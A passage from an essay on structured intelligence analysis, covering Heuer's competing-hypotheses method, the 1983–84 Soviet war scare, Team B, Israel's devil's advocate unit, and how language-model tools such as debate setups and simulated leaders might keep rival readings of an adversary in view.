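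8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

Heuer considered the matrix the most important step and the one furthest from analysts' normal habits. It is meant to identify the diagnostic evidence. In a worked example with invented evidence, he asked whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement had no diagnostic value, since he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents had some diagnostic value, because Iraq was more likely to send them if it was planning an attack.

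Heuer also distinguished a disproved hypothesis from an unproven one. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication of a test in the near term. But one would also expect to see no signs if India was hiding its preparations. Heuer advised analysts about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask first whether the evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true.

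Heuer did not promise correct answers. People are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and if the right explanation has no column, analysts won't find it by examining the others carefully. He also thought that more than seven hypotheses might be unmanageable. Analysts often finish the exercise less sure than when they began, which he thought accurately reflected thin evidence. Researchers have since tested whether the procedure improves judgment, with mixed results.

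### What American rules require

ICD 203, the directive that contains the American scale of likelihood, also requires analysts to consider alternatives. ODNI defines this as systematically evaluating differing hypotheses to explain events, explore near-term outcomes or imagine possible futures. It is particularly important when a major judgment is very uncertain or complex, or when an improbable event would have large effects. For each alternative, analysts should discuss factors such as its assumptions, likelihood and implications for American interests, and name indicators that would make it more or less likely.

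The duty applies to analysis written with the help of AI. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers readers to ICD 203 on analytic bias.

ICD 203 leaves the layout of the brief open, and two of its other standards favor a single answer. Analysts must put a clear main message up front, and they must not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. An agency can therefore comply by giving one reading in the headline and dismissing the others in a later paragraph. Two American estimates from 1984, written long before the directive, show how little protection such a paragraph can give.

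### The war scare of 1983 and 1984

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Moscow had already ordered its intelligence officers abroad to look for signs of an American first strike, and the Soviet media had been warning of war. American analysts had to decide whether Soviet leaders were really afraid.

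The Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (May 1984) expressed a strong belief that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". It described the talk of war as mainly propaganda, meant to discredit American policy and stir up pressure for peace abroad. It saw "a very low probability" that the top leaders were seriously worried about an imminent nuclear war.

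The analysts considered alternative explanations but found a reason to set each one aside. They asked whether American exercises and reconnaissance had alarmed Moscow, whether the Soviets were masking preparations for their own attack, and whether a weak general secretary had let hard-line factions take over. The CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report* records a meeting, apparently that spring, at which the senior intelligence officer for the Soviet Union offered four possible explanations for the same events. In the body of the estimate, the analysts even called it conceivable that the propaganda reflected "a genuine Soviet worry about a near-future attack on them".

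Six years later the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the episode in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The board concluded that the fear had probably been real and that analysts had given that possibility too little weight. As a result, it wrote, the president received assessments that "understated the risks to the United States". It was more troubled by how the analysts had reached their conclusion and by their "explaining away facts inconsistent with" it. Although the analysts had mentioned other scenarios, the board considered their estimates to be forecasts of a single outcome.

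The analysts' main argument that Soviet leaders were not afraid was that they had seen no alert across the whole of the Soviet armed forces. They wrote that Moscow, by alerting only selected air units, "clearly revealed" that it did not think NATO might attack. The lack of a general alert would be good evidence if frightened leaders were sure to order one, but the analysts never specified what precautions they would expect from leaders who were afraid and did not want to provoke anyone. Some intelligence officers later told the board that a limited, deliberate alert was just what such leaders might have ordered. Analysts had also apparently assumed that units about which they had no information had not raised their readiness. In Heuer's terms, the hypothesis that Soviet leaders were afraid was unproven, but the analysts wrote as if they had disproved it.

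At the end of the May estimate, the analysts said they had inadequate information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind, how political differences in the Kremlin affected military operations, and how the Soviets had read recent American exercises. They wrote that they were confident "notwithstanding these uncertainties", but it is hard to see how anyone could rule out fear without knowing these things.

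Better evidence was available in June 1984, when William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent President Reagan a memorandum from his warning staff with what he called "a rather stunning array of indicators". The Soviet army had stopped helping with the harvest, factories had switched from tractors to tanks, and soldiers were serving longer tours. Casey pointed out that these measures were expensive. A government that only wants to frighten foreigners can use speeches, so expensive preparations at home are more likely if the fear is genuine. Reagan found the memorandum "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, doubted that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike because he knew how preposterous the idea was, and this reasoning comes close to mirror imaging.

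In August the analysts repeated their May judgment almost word for word. Within about three months, the intelligence community had given the White House two conflicting accounts of Soviet fear, neither of which set out the competing explanations on equal terms.

### What the board wanted instead

For matters of national survival, the board asked for "a full statement of each major, possible interpretation" of the evidence. It suggested three here. Soviet leaders might have been using propaganda to slow the American arms buildup, with no change in their strategic thinking. A power struggle or a failing economy might have made it useful to exaggerate the American threat. Or they might have believed that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. Analysts would then give each scenario a rough probability and, separately, assess the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting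 it. The figures below are invented to illustrate this, with losses in arbitrary units.

| Scenario | Probability that it is correct | Loss if wrongly rejected | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Power struggle or scapegoating | 30% | 4 | 1.2 |
| Genuine fear of a first strike | 20% | 40 | 8.0 |

The board accepted that an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have considered genuine fear the least likely of the three explanations. It is also the least likely on these figures, but it still deserves the most precaution. Washington was unlikely to raise the risk of war by wrongly believing that Moscow was afraid, but if it wrongly dismissed the fear, it might have held a provocative exercise or moved forces in a way that set off Soviet warning systems.

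People who want calibrated estimates could accept all of this, since they also multiply probabilities by consequences. The board disagreed with them about what analysts should do when information about an adversary's intentions is inadequate. It wrote that analysts should then "withstand the pressure to arrive at a single judgment". It also did not want agencies to argue the matter out in front of the president, and wrote that an estimate was not the work of "a governmental debating society".

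The board may have been wrong about Soviet fear. It relied partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, after the estimates. Gordievsky himself had never believed in the threat and suspected that the alarm in Moscow might be an internal political ploy. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's official history of the period concludes that the cause of the Soviet reaction remains unclear. The note reproduces a later memorandum by American intelligence officials, who suggested that Yuri Andropov might have played up the threat to win the military's support for his rise to power. (The State Department has since deleted records of the episode from that history, as the National Security Archive (2025) reported.)

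This doubt weakens the board's own reading of events but supports its argument about procedure. If fear, propaganda and Kremlin politics could each still explain the record years later, analysts in 1984 had little reason to rule any of them out.

The *Editorial Note* also contains the recollections of Leonard Perroots, who was the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe in November 1983. He learned that Soviet units in East Germany were arming fighter-bombers, perhaps 108 or more. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, and Perroots advised waiting because he thought the evidence was insufficient. Weeks later he saw a report that another Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote in 1989 that he was not certain what he would have advised if he had known at the time what he found out later.

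The armed aircraft were alarming, but they didn't reveal Soviet intentions, since a Soviet government might arm them out of fear or to prepare an attack. As in Jervis's two models, raising American readiness would have been prudent if the Soviets were preparing an attack but dangerous if they were afraid. More reports of the same kind could have alarmed Perroots without helping him judge which was true. He also needed to understand how the exercise looked from Moscow. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, note that the exercise followed an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence, and that it included new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

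### Putting probabilities in the matrix

Heuer's basic matrix uses pluses and minuses, and he warned that counting the minuses gives only a rough ranking. Suppose two readings start out equally likely. Two facts count against reading A, each of which had a 40% chance if A were true. One fact counts against reading B, and it had only a 5% chance if B were true. If the evidence otherwise fits both readings perfectly, the combined evidence had a 16% chance under A (0.4 × 0.4) and a 5% chance under B. Reading A is more than three times as likely as B, although it has twice as many minuses.

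For analysts who want more precision, Heuer suggested writing in each cell the probability of seeing that item of evidence if the hypothesis were true. The analyst can then use Bayes' rule to update the estimate, multiplying each hypothesis's probability before the new evidence by the number in its cell. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

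This table applies the rule to three readings of Soviet intentions on 27 October 1962. Khrushchev may be in control and bargaining, his colleagues may have overruled him, or Moscow may be stalling while it finishes the missile sites. The starting figures are illustrative.

| | Bargaining | Overruled | Stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the second letter | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of such a letter under this reading | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
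| Probability after the letter | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| Chance of an attack on a U-2 under this reading | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability after the attack | 21% | 60% | 20% |

For the letter, the three products are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.12, which add up to 0.61. Dividing 0.25 by 0.61 gives 41% for bargaining. The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

Bargaining falls from the most probable reading to about one chance in five, although Soviet records later showed that it was the best of the three. Most of the error comes from the attack on the U-2. The letter is 1.6 times as probable if colleagues had overruled Khrushchev as it is if he was bargaining (0.8 divided by 0.5), while the attack is three times as probable. The figures for the attack depend on the unstated assumption that Moscow ordered it. Soviet officers in Cuba made the decision by themselves, so events in the Kremlin did not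 affect the chance of an attack, and all three cells should contain the same number. Any such number cancels out in the division, so the probabilities stay at 41, 39 and 20%.

An analyst in Washington could not have known whether Moscow ordered the attack or local officers acted without an order, but could have allowed for both. Suppose the chance that Moscow orders an attack is 10% if it is bargaining, 30% if it has been overruled and 20% if it is stalling, and that local officers have a 20% chance of firing without an order under any reading. The total chance of an attack is then 28%, 44% and 36% respectively. After the attack, the analyst would put the probabilities at about 32% for bargaining, 48% for overruled and 20% for stalling. The attack still favors the wrong reading, but it moves the estimate less than half as far as it would if the analyst assumed Moscow had given the order.

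The multiplication also treats the letter and the attack as independent evidence. Kennedy's advisers tended to see them as two products of one Soviet decision. If they had been right, multiplying both sets of figures would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

So the matrix can lead a careful analyst to a wrong answer. Its advantage over a paragraph is that the mistake is in one row, so someone who disagrees about the U-2 can change that row and see how much of the conclusion still holds.

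### Software that keeps several interpretations

Heuer's procedure is slow, and a crisis leaves little time for it. A contributor to The Cipher Brief argues in an opinion piece that AI tools can now test alternative hypotheses on a scale analysts could never manage by hand. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

In the late 2010s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, started a program called Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA) for situations in which sources conflict or try to deceive. An AIDA system was supposed to keep the contradictions and build several accounts from them, rather than merge everything into one.

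First, software extracted people, places and events from text, images and video in several languages, and linked each to its source. A second component matched mentions of the same person or event across documents but kept conflicting claims. The last component searched the results for sets of consistent claims and returned each set as a hypothesis. For the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, for example, such a system should produce one account in which separatists fired the missile and another in which Ukrainian forces did, each with its supporting reports.

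The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested the components in open evaluations, using events in Ukraine in 2014 and 2015 as an early scenario. The developers of GAIA, a system for the extraction stage, reported top performance in the 2019 round. That ranking compares GAIA with the other entrants at building a store of facts, but it doesn't establish that an analyst could rely on accounts built from the store, because errors in the early stages accumulate. If an account needs five links between facts and each has an 80% chance of being correct, all five are correct only about a third of the time. The accounts also concern what happened. An AIDA system could report that two sources gave different motives for an act, but it had no special means of working out a motive that no source had mentioned.

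Most decision support systems recommend an answer and then explain it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the Australian computer scientist Tim Miller argues that people often accept such recommendations too readily or ignore them, partly because the explanation covers only the machine's answer, not the one the person has in mind. He proposes an alternative, *evaluative AI*, in which the system helps the user see which options are worth considering but doesn't recommend one. The user chooses an option to examine, the system gives the evidence for and against it, and the user can then go on to another. A president who suspected that Moscow was stalling would get the best case for and against that explanation, and could then ask for the same on the explanation that it was bargaining.

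One way to measure such evidence is to divide the probability of a fact if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. With the illustrative figures for 1962, the second letter's ratio is about 1.5 for the "overruled" reading, 0.7 for "bargaining" and almost exactly 1 for "stalling". A display could therefore list the letter as evidence for the first reading, against the second and irrelevant to the third, without ranking the readings.

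The calculation still uses the ranking, however. If bargaining is false, one of the other two readings must be true, and the software has to weight each one. The chance of the letter if bargaining is false is 0.72, the average of 0.8 and 0.6 weighted by the other readings' starting probabilities of 30% and 20%. Evaluative AI can hide these weights from a user who might rely on them too heavily, but its developers still have to choose them.

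### Asking a language model to do ACH

Language models can attempt every step of Heuer's procedure in ordinary prose. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a related task, using three fictional cases from training and competitions. In each case, the analyst has to uncover a plot from between 41 and 111 short reports, some of them irrelevant. When given as many reports as would fit and asked for the hidden story, the models mostly summarized the documents.

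The researchers then built a system that condensed each report to a single piece of evidence, searched for earlier pieces that seemed related, and had the model join them under a hypothesis in a growing tree. They scored how well it separated relevant reports from irrelevant ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The full system scored 0.81, 0.78 and 0.65 on the three cases, while a method that only grouped similar documents scored 0.65, 0.72 and 0.56. Yousuf and his colleagues still judged the models' reasoning superficial.

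The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, far weaker than those in use in late 2026, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design is more instructive. Each "hypothesis" was a thread of connected events rather than a rival explanation of the same events, and the system took the largest chain as its main result. This favors the story that can accommodate the most reports. Heuer advised against this because it is easy to compile a long list of consistent evidence for almost any reasonable explanation.

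A developer who wants ACH from a language model also has to work around the way the model writes. If it produces the whole matrix in one reply, it may favor a reading in the opening lines and then fill in the cells to match. Separate requests reduce this danger:

- One request asks for the readings, including any that would call for a different response.
- Another extracts the evidence and quotes the passage behind each item.
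- The software then asks about each cell by itself: if this reading were true, how probable is this report? The model sees neither the other cells nor a running total.
- Ordinary code does the multiplication, then repeats it with each item of evidence removed in turn.

Five readings and twenty items make 100 cells, and a machine can finish the requests for them, one per cell, in minutes. Removing items one at a time carries out Heuer's sixth step automatically. In the 1962 example, removing the letter leaves about 28% for "bargaining", 50% for "overruled" and 22% for "stalling". Removing the attack on the U-2 leaves about 41%, 39% and 20%, so "overruled" is no longer the most likely reading. The software would have identified the U-2 attack as the item to investigate, though it could not have shown Kennedy who ordered it.

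Answers from the same model are not independent, even when they are requested separately. A mistaken assumption about how the Soviet military worked could distort a whole row of the matrix. A reviewer should therefore start with the few cells that decide the result and check whether the figures depend on an unstated assumption.

### What the leader would see

A leader has no time to read a 100-cell matrix, so the brief can include only part of it. It needs to give the readings, the evidence that distinguishes them, what to expect next under each one, and what would refute it. Readings that call for the same response can share a column. Evidence that fits every reading can go in an annex, however dramatic.

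The predictions are useful only if they differ and can be checked before the leader has to act. "Soviet archives will show who wrote the letter" can't be checked in time. The advisory board complained that the analysts of 1984 had offered almost no such signposts apart from vague references to a full mobilization. Heuer argued that writing signposts down in advance also makes it harder for analysts to explain away awkward events.

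Heuer knew that many analysts dislike this format because alternatives lengthen a report and make the main argument less persuasive, and because a reader may seize on one that the analyst has rejected. The brief for the evening of 27 October 1962 might look like this, with the probabilities taken from the illustrative table.

> Three explanations fit the change in Khrushchev's terms. We cannot rule out any of them tonight.

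| | Khrushchev is bargaining | Colleagues have overruled him | Moscow is stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | The new letter clearly offers to remove the missiles, and names a price. | He sent the first letter without clearances. The new one is public and demands more. | Work on the missile sites continues. A trade involving NATO would take time to arrange. |
| Evidence against | He has announced the new terms to the world, which makes it harder to accept less. | Colleagues who wanted a confrontation had no need to offer a trade. | A specific public offer will be embarrassing to withdraw. |
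| What to expect next | A private hint that he would settle for less | No more personal letters, and further attacks on our aircraft | Proposals for long talks while work on the sites speeds up |
| What would refute it | He rejects a pledge not to invade, even with a private assurance about Turkey. | He quickly makes a new concession in his own name. | Work on the sites stops, and he accepts inspection. |
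| Danger if we wrongly dismiss it | We go to war over a price he would have lowered. | We rely on a promise he cannot keep. | More missiles become ready to fire while we negotiate. |
| Probability if Moscow ordered the attack on the U-2 | 21% | 60% | 20% |
| Probability if officers in Cuba decided alone | 41% | 39% | 20% |

> The attack on the U-2 helps us choose between these explanations only if Moscow ordered it, and we do not know whether it did. If Soviet officers in Cuba fired on their own authority, we cannot infer Khrushchev's position from the attack. A second attack, after Moscow has had time to forbid one, would make an order from Moscow more likely.

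## The view that separate voices should argue or act out each reading

A side-by-side table of readings normally has one author, who is likely to favor one of them. The American analysts of 1984 listed several explanations for Soviet behavior, then found a reason to dismiss every one but their own. Supporters of separate voices think this bias is hard to avoid, because people who have rejected a reading look less hard for evidence supporting it and tend to stop at the first good objection. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who wants to understand opposing arguments must hear them "from persons who actually believe them".

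On this view, each reading should have its own advocate, which may be a person, a team or a language model. The advocates make their cases to the leader, or to someone who judges on the leader's behalf. Some developers go further and have a model speak as the opposing leader, so that analysts can question it.

### Multiple advocacy

The best-known plan of this kind is *multiple advocacy*, which the Stanford political scientist Alexander George proposed for American foreign policy. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972), he gave the president three tasks:

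- Make sure that every serious option has an advocate.
- Make up for differences in the advocates' resources.
- Watch for malfunctions in the debate and correct them before they affect the decision.

George was writing about policy options, but the same tasks apply to readings of an opponent. When departments bargain without supervision, the official with the most resources can win with a weak argument. These resources include access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press. George therefore wanted a neutral "custodian" on the president's staff to keep the contest fair. The advocates did not have to agree, because the president would listen and then decide.

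Most of George's advocates would believe what they said, since they would come from departments with different experience and interests, whereas a devil's advocate opposes whatever the group favors. George cited James Thomson's account of how the Johnson administration "domesticated" its doubters over Vietnam. Officials could listen politely to the house dissenter, feel that they had heard the other side, and carry on as before. Thirty years later, George and Eric Stern reviewed the research in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* and concluded that devil's advocates reduce conformity somewhat but are hard to use well.

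George also expected short, stressful crises to strain multiple advocacy just when leaders needed it most. A president with a few hours can't easily assemble equally skilled advocates for five readings, but language models could supply them, which is much of the appeal of using them.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence had plenty of warning signs before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, but the attack still surprised Israel because senior analysts were convinced that Egypt was not ready for war. The Agranat Commission, a state inquiry, recommended changes, and the army set up a unit to challenge the prevailing assessment. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

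Israel also tried something closer to multiple advocacy. In *7 October*, Bar (2024) describes how the Mossad and the Shin Bet, the foreign and domestic security services, acquired analytic departments that could take their own estimates straight to political leaders. He writes that consensus returned over the years. The devil's advocate unit lost officers, its commander's rank fell, and by October 2023 it was no longer relevant. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*, only a handful of staff remained.

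Before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023 and killed almost 1,200 people, the unit nevertheless questioned the accepted view that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes the warnings given by the unit's head, based on a letter of his that Israel's Channel 12 obtained. He wrote notes on 21 and 26 September arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and sent them to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. He repeated the argument at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th and in front of the head of military intelligence the next day. He reasoned that Hamas saw Israel and Saudi Arabia moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority recovering, and had a motive to disrupt both.

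The officer wrote this letter in December, when he had a strong motive to present his warnings favorably. But he gave exact dates and said the notes had gone to many readers, who could have contradicted him. If his account is right, the unit produced the correct reading about two weeks before the attack and delivered it to the right people, who did not act on it.

Part of the explanation may be that an assigned dissenter's objection carries little information by itself. Suppose leaders think there is a 2% chance of an attack this month. An ordinary analyst warns in 40% of the months when an attack is coming and in 5% of the others, so a warning should raise the estimate to about 14%. A unit ordered to object every month will do so whether or not an attack is coming, so its objection should leave the estimate at 2%. Busy leaders who learn this stop reading the dissents, which become a formality.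 They then miss the evidence in the dissenter's argument, which can be informative even when the objection is not. In September 2023, the unit's argument about motive was a good reason to look again at reports from surveillance soldiers on the Gaza border, who had seen signs of preparation.

Better staffing might not have been enough. Stein (2024) argues that accounts of the surprise should include political leaders' worldviews and the resulting priorities, as well as the psychology and organization of the intelligence services. To accept a dissenting note, such leaders would have to give up a policy as well as an estimate.

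### Team A and Team B

The United States tried separate voices on a larger scale in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which would later criticize the handling of the war scare, believed that official analysts were too complacent about Soviet nuclear forces. It had some grounds for this, since analysts in 1964 had expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, and it had 1,371. George Bush, the director of central intelligence, agreed to let outsiders examine the same secret data as the official analysts and write a competing assessment.

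Of the three outside teams, two dealt with technical questions and the third with Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually means the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, and "Team A" means the government analysts who wrote the official estimate. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the team's members were drawn from experts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. They had at most twelve weeks.

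Team B's main charge was mirror imaging. Photographs and intercepts had given the analysts excellent data on Soviet weapons, and they had concentrated on "what rather than why or what for". When they had to explain motives, they assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts concluded that Moscow was building missiles mainly to deter an attack. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted the greatest superiority they could get and believed a nuclear war could be fought and won. It thought they might feel strong enough within ten years to challenge the West directly.

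Team A's members disagreed about Soviet intentions. Their estimate, completed in December 1976, said that the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better off than the United States if war came. It did not say whether the Soviets thought they could achieve this. The State Department's analysts doubted that Soviet leaders saw victory as a practical goal, while the military intelligence services believed that they did.

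Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, later compared these judgments with the record. He concluded in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that nearly all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong.

| Subject | Team B's judgment in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile missile | Official analysts were wrong to expect only a small program | The Soviet Union deployed none |
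| Mobile defenses against missiles | The Soviet Union would field them | It did not |
| Military spending | The needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to restrain strategic forces | Growth in total military spending slowed to about 2% a year, and weapons purchases hardly grew |
| Soviet confidence within ten years | Possibly enough for direct military challenges to the West | Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking disarmament |

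Team B found it ominous that the United States had no intelligence on a new Soviet method of hunting submarines. An advocate who can treat both the presence and the absence of evidence as support can't lose the argument, so a judge should give the case less weight.

Official analysts made serious mistakes too. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet documents to check American estimates of missile accuracy. The Americans thought half the warheads on the improved missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 meters of their targets. Soviet planners put the distance at 350 to 400 meters. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union took until 1991 to gain the ability to destroy American missile silos that US intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. Podvig thinks Team B influenced the official estimates, whereas Garthoff attributes most of the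 change to new test data.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) blames mainly the way the exercise was set up, rather than the method itself. The committee approved of outside criticism but found that the membership of Team B had "predetermined" its conclusions. The agencies had also sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, the inequality of resources that had worried George in 1972. The debates over technical questions went much better, with real give-and-take. Those teams could appeal to measurements, which were not available for the Soviet leadership's intentions.

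Two senators on the committee defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that the experiment needed people who disagreed with earlier estimates, because it was meant to find out why those estimates had gone wrong. Malcolm Wallop wanted more teams, each making "the best possible case" from the evidence. Their colleague Gary Hart thought the exercise had been cover for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. The CIA's declassified commentary *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* called one of the team's charges "far too simplistic" but accepted that too little intelligence effort had gone into understanding the motives behind Soviet policy.

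Moynihan and Wallop were right that an advocate need not be balanced, but the readings as a whole should be, and in this case nobody argued for a vital one. Podvig concludes that the inertia of the Soviet military industry was the main force behind the buildup. Soviet leaders had chosen to build three new missiles at once largely to satisfy the bureaus that designed them. According to History News Network, an American study after the Cold War similarly concluded that US analysts had exaggerated how aggressive Soviet intentions were because they underestimated the defense industry's influence. Team B had described a system in which "the same body of men" administered everything. Both sides debated what the Soviet leadership wanted, but they also needed to ask how much of the buildup the leadership had really chosen.

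In January 1977 Bush tried another format. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, he introduced an estimate that set out two arguments without choosing between them. According to one, Soviet leaders thought history was moving their way and were pursuing superiority as a practical, planned objective. According to the other, they were taking advantages where they could and had no realistic hope of a war-winning force. Bush left out which agencies held which view because he thought it would distract readers from understanding the dispute. This removed the influence of rank and reputation, but it also meant readers could not question the people who believed each argument.

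### Models that argue assigned sides

Language models remove some of these difficulties. One model can argue every reading, so no advocate has more rank or experience than another, and adding a third or fifth advocate costs almost nothing. The main design comes from research on AI safety. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two models to debate each other in front of a human judge, as a way to supervise systems that know more than the judge does. A version for rival readings could work as follows:

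1. A person or a separate model lists the readings. The list should include at least one in which the opposing leader did not choose the act.
2. The software starts a fresh copy of the model for each reading and gives every copy the same evidence and the same word limit.
3. Each copy writes the strongest honest case for its reading and quotes the passage behind every factual claim. Ordinary code checks that the quotations exist.
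4. Each copy answers the others and names the fact that is hardest for its own reading to explain.
5. A judge, who may be a staff officer or another model, identifies the claims on which the dispute turns. A model judge should see the cases in several different orders, in case it favors whichever comes first or last.

Fresh copies of the model, like the separate requests for an ACH matrix, help keep the first reading from influencing the rest. A copy may still write a weaker case for a reading that was rare in its training text, and the copies may share blind spots.

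Irving and his colleagues hoped that the debaters would narrow a complicated dispute to one point simple enough for the judge to check. This works if the disputed point is whether a document contains a sentence. On the evening of 27 October 1962, the dispute over Khrushchev's letters would have narrowed to who had approved the second one, and nobody in Washington could check that. The judge would have had to go by how plausible each case sounded. A debate could still have helped by identifying the missing fact and stopping the advisers from treating a guess about it as settled.

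A simpler design adds one model to a group of people as a devil's advocate. It reads the draft or follows the discussion, works out which reading the group is settling on, and writes the best case against it. Unlike the Israeli officer, it has no career or superior to worry about. But its users know it will always object, so they have the same reason to ignore it.

A developer can reduce this problem by having one copy rank the readings and another argue against the group's favorite. The first copy ranks them before the discussion starts, without being told which one the group prefers, and the software saves the result. The second copy argues during the discussion, and the brief labels its objection as assigned. If the first copy also ranked another reading above the favorite, its disagreement is stronger evidence than the assigned objection, because it was free to agree.

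### Simulated leaders

A system can also simulate Khrushchev himself instead of having an advocate argue about him. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a January 2025 New York Times article, reports that the CIA spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Teams of analysts already used secret and public information to write profiles that predict leaders' behavior, and the chatbot now helps with that work. Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer, praised it as an example of quick and cheap deployment.

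Nover noted at the time, in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, that the agency did not explain what technology the tool used, whether contractors had helped, or how it protected the conversations. The agency also did not publish any figures on how often the virtual leaders had predicted what the real ones did. John Ratcliffe, who became director soon afterward, has continued to push for rapid adoption of AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, quotes him saying that the agency must not wait for "a risk-free approach to emerging tech".

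Anyone with access to a language model can build a basic simulated leader. The developer collects the leader's speeches, letters and interviews, and reports from people who have met him. The developer then writes instructions for the model to answer as the leader, describing his aims, habits and knowledge on a given date. When an analyst asks a question, a search program finds the most relevant passages in the collection and adds them to the instructions, and the model writes a reply in character. The developer may also train the model further on the leader's own words so that it sounds more like him.

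The instructions usually tell the model to speak as the leader and explain his decision, which assumes that he made it. The analyst no longer notices this assumption once the conversation begins. Suppose an analyst asks a virtual Khrushchev a hundred times whether he would settle for a pledge not to invade Cuba, and he agrees ninety times. If there is a 40% chance that hard-line colleagues are in charge instead, and only a 20% chance that they would accept, the probability of a settlement is 62% (0.6 × 90% plus 0.4 × 20%). Asking a thousand more times would make the 90% figure more stable but provide no evidence about who is in charge.

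The simulation may also learn a leader's speeches better than the private calculations, because most of what a leader leaves behind is public. Historical tests are easy to misjudge. If a virtual Khrushchev agrees to remove the missiles, the model may be drawing on his letters or on accounts of how the crisis ended. A fair test would use decisions made after the model's training data ends and score the replies like any other forecast.

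Analysts can easily mistake a vivid character's words for evidence. Llewellyn Thompson, who knew Khrushchev well, gave too much weight to one explosive conversation about Berlin. A chatbot playing an adversary can produce a conversation like that on demand. Its angry reply is a guess based on the collected documents and the model's training, so an analyst who adds it to those documents as new evidence counts the same evidence twice. Software can help by showing each statement's source beside it and marking statements that have none. It could also answer in the third person by default ("he would probably refuse, because..."), which is duller but reminds the analyst that the answer is a guess.

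### Simulated factions

If it is unclear who makes the adversary's decisions, a developer can simulate several people on the other side. For October 1962, these might be Khrushchev, a hard-line colleague, the defense minister and the Soviet commander in Cuba. Each copy of the model gets one person's aims and only the information that person would have had. Ordinary code applies the rules about who can give which orders and how long a message takes to arrive. The developer runs the simulation many times and looks at the different ways the same event can come about.

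This could have been useful on the night of the 27th. In some runs, the commander would have asked Moscow for permission to fire, received no answer and faced an American plane overhead. Even one such run would have shown Kennedy's advisers a possibility that most of them had overlooked.

The number of runs in which the officers fired would have meant much less. If they fired in 60 runs out of 200, the 30% would depend largely on how strictly the developer had told them to obey. A developer who left out the local commanders would never have seen them fire. Including the hard-line colleague carries the opposite risk, because he will give speeches and win some of the arguments, which would have made the false story that Khrushchev had been overruled more convincing. A simulation of factions should therefore include runs in which the supposed rivals agree with the leader, as the Presidium notes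 show that Khrushchev's colleagues did.

### How the crisis looks from the other side

The political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler see a different use for these systems in an article on the Cuban crisis, summarized in Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* They argue that AI can help leaders work out an opponent's possible motives because it analyzes the situation without emotion. They want it to complement human judgment and leave people in control. They point out that AI can't feel fear or trust, which influence what leaders on both sides do.

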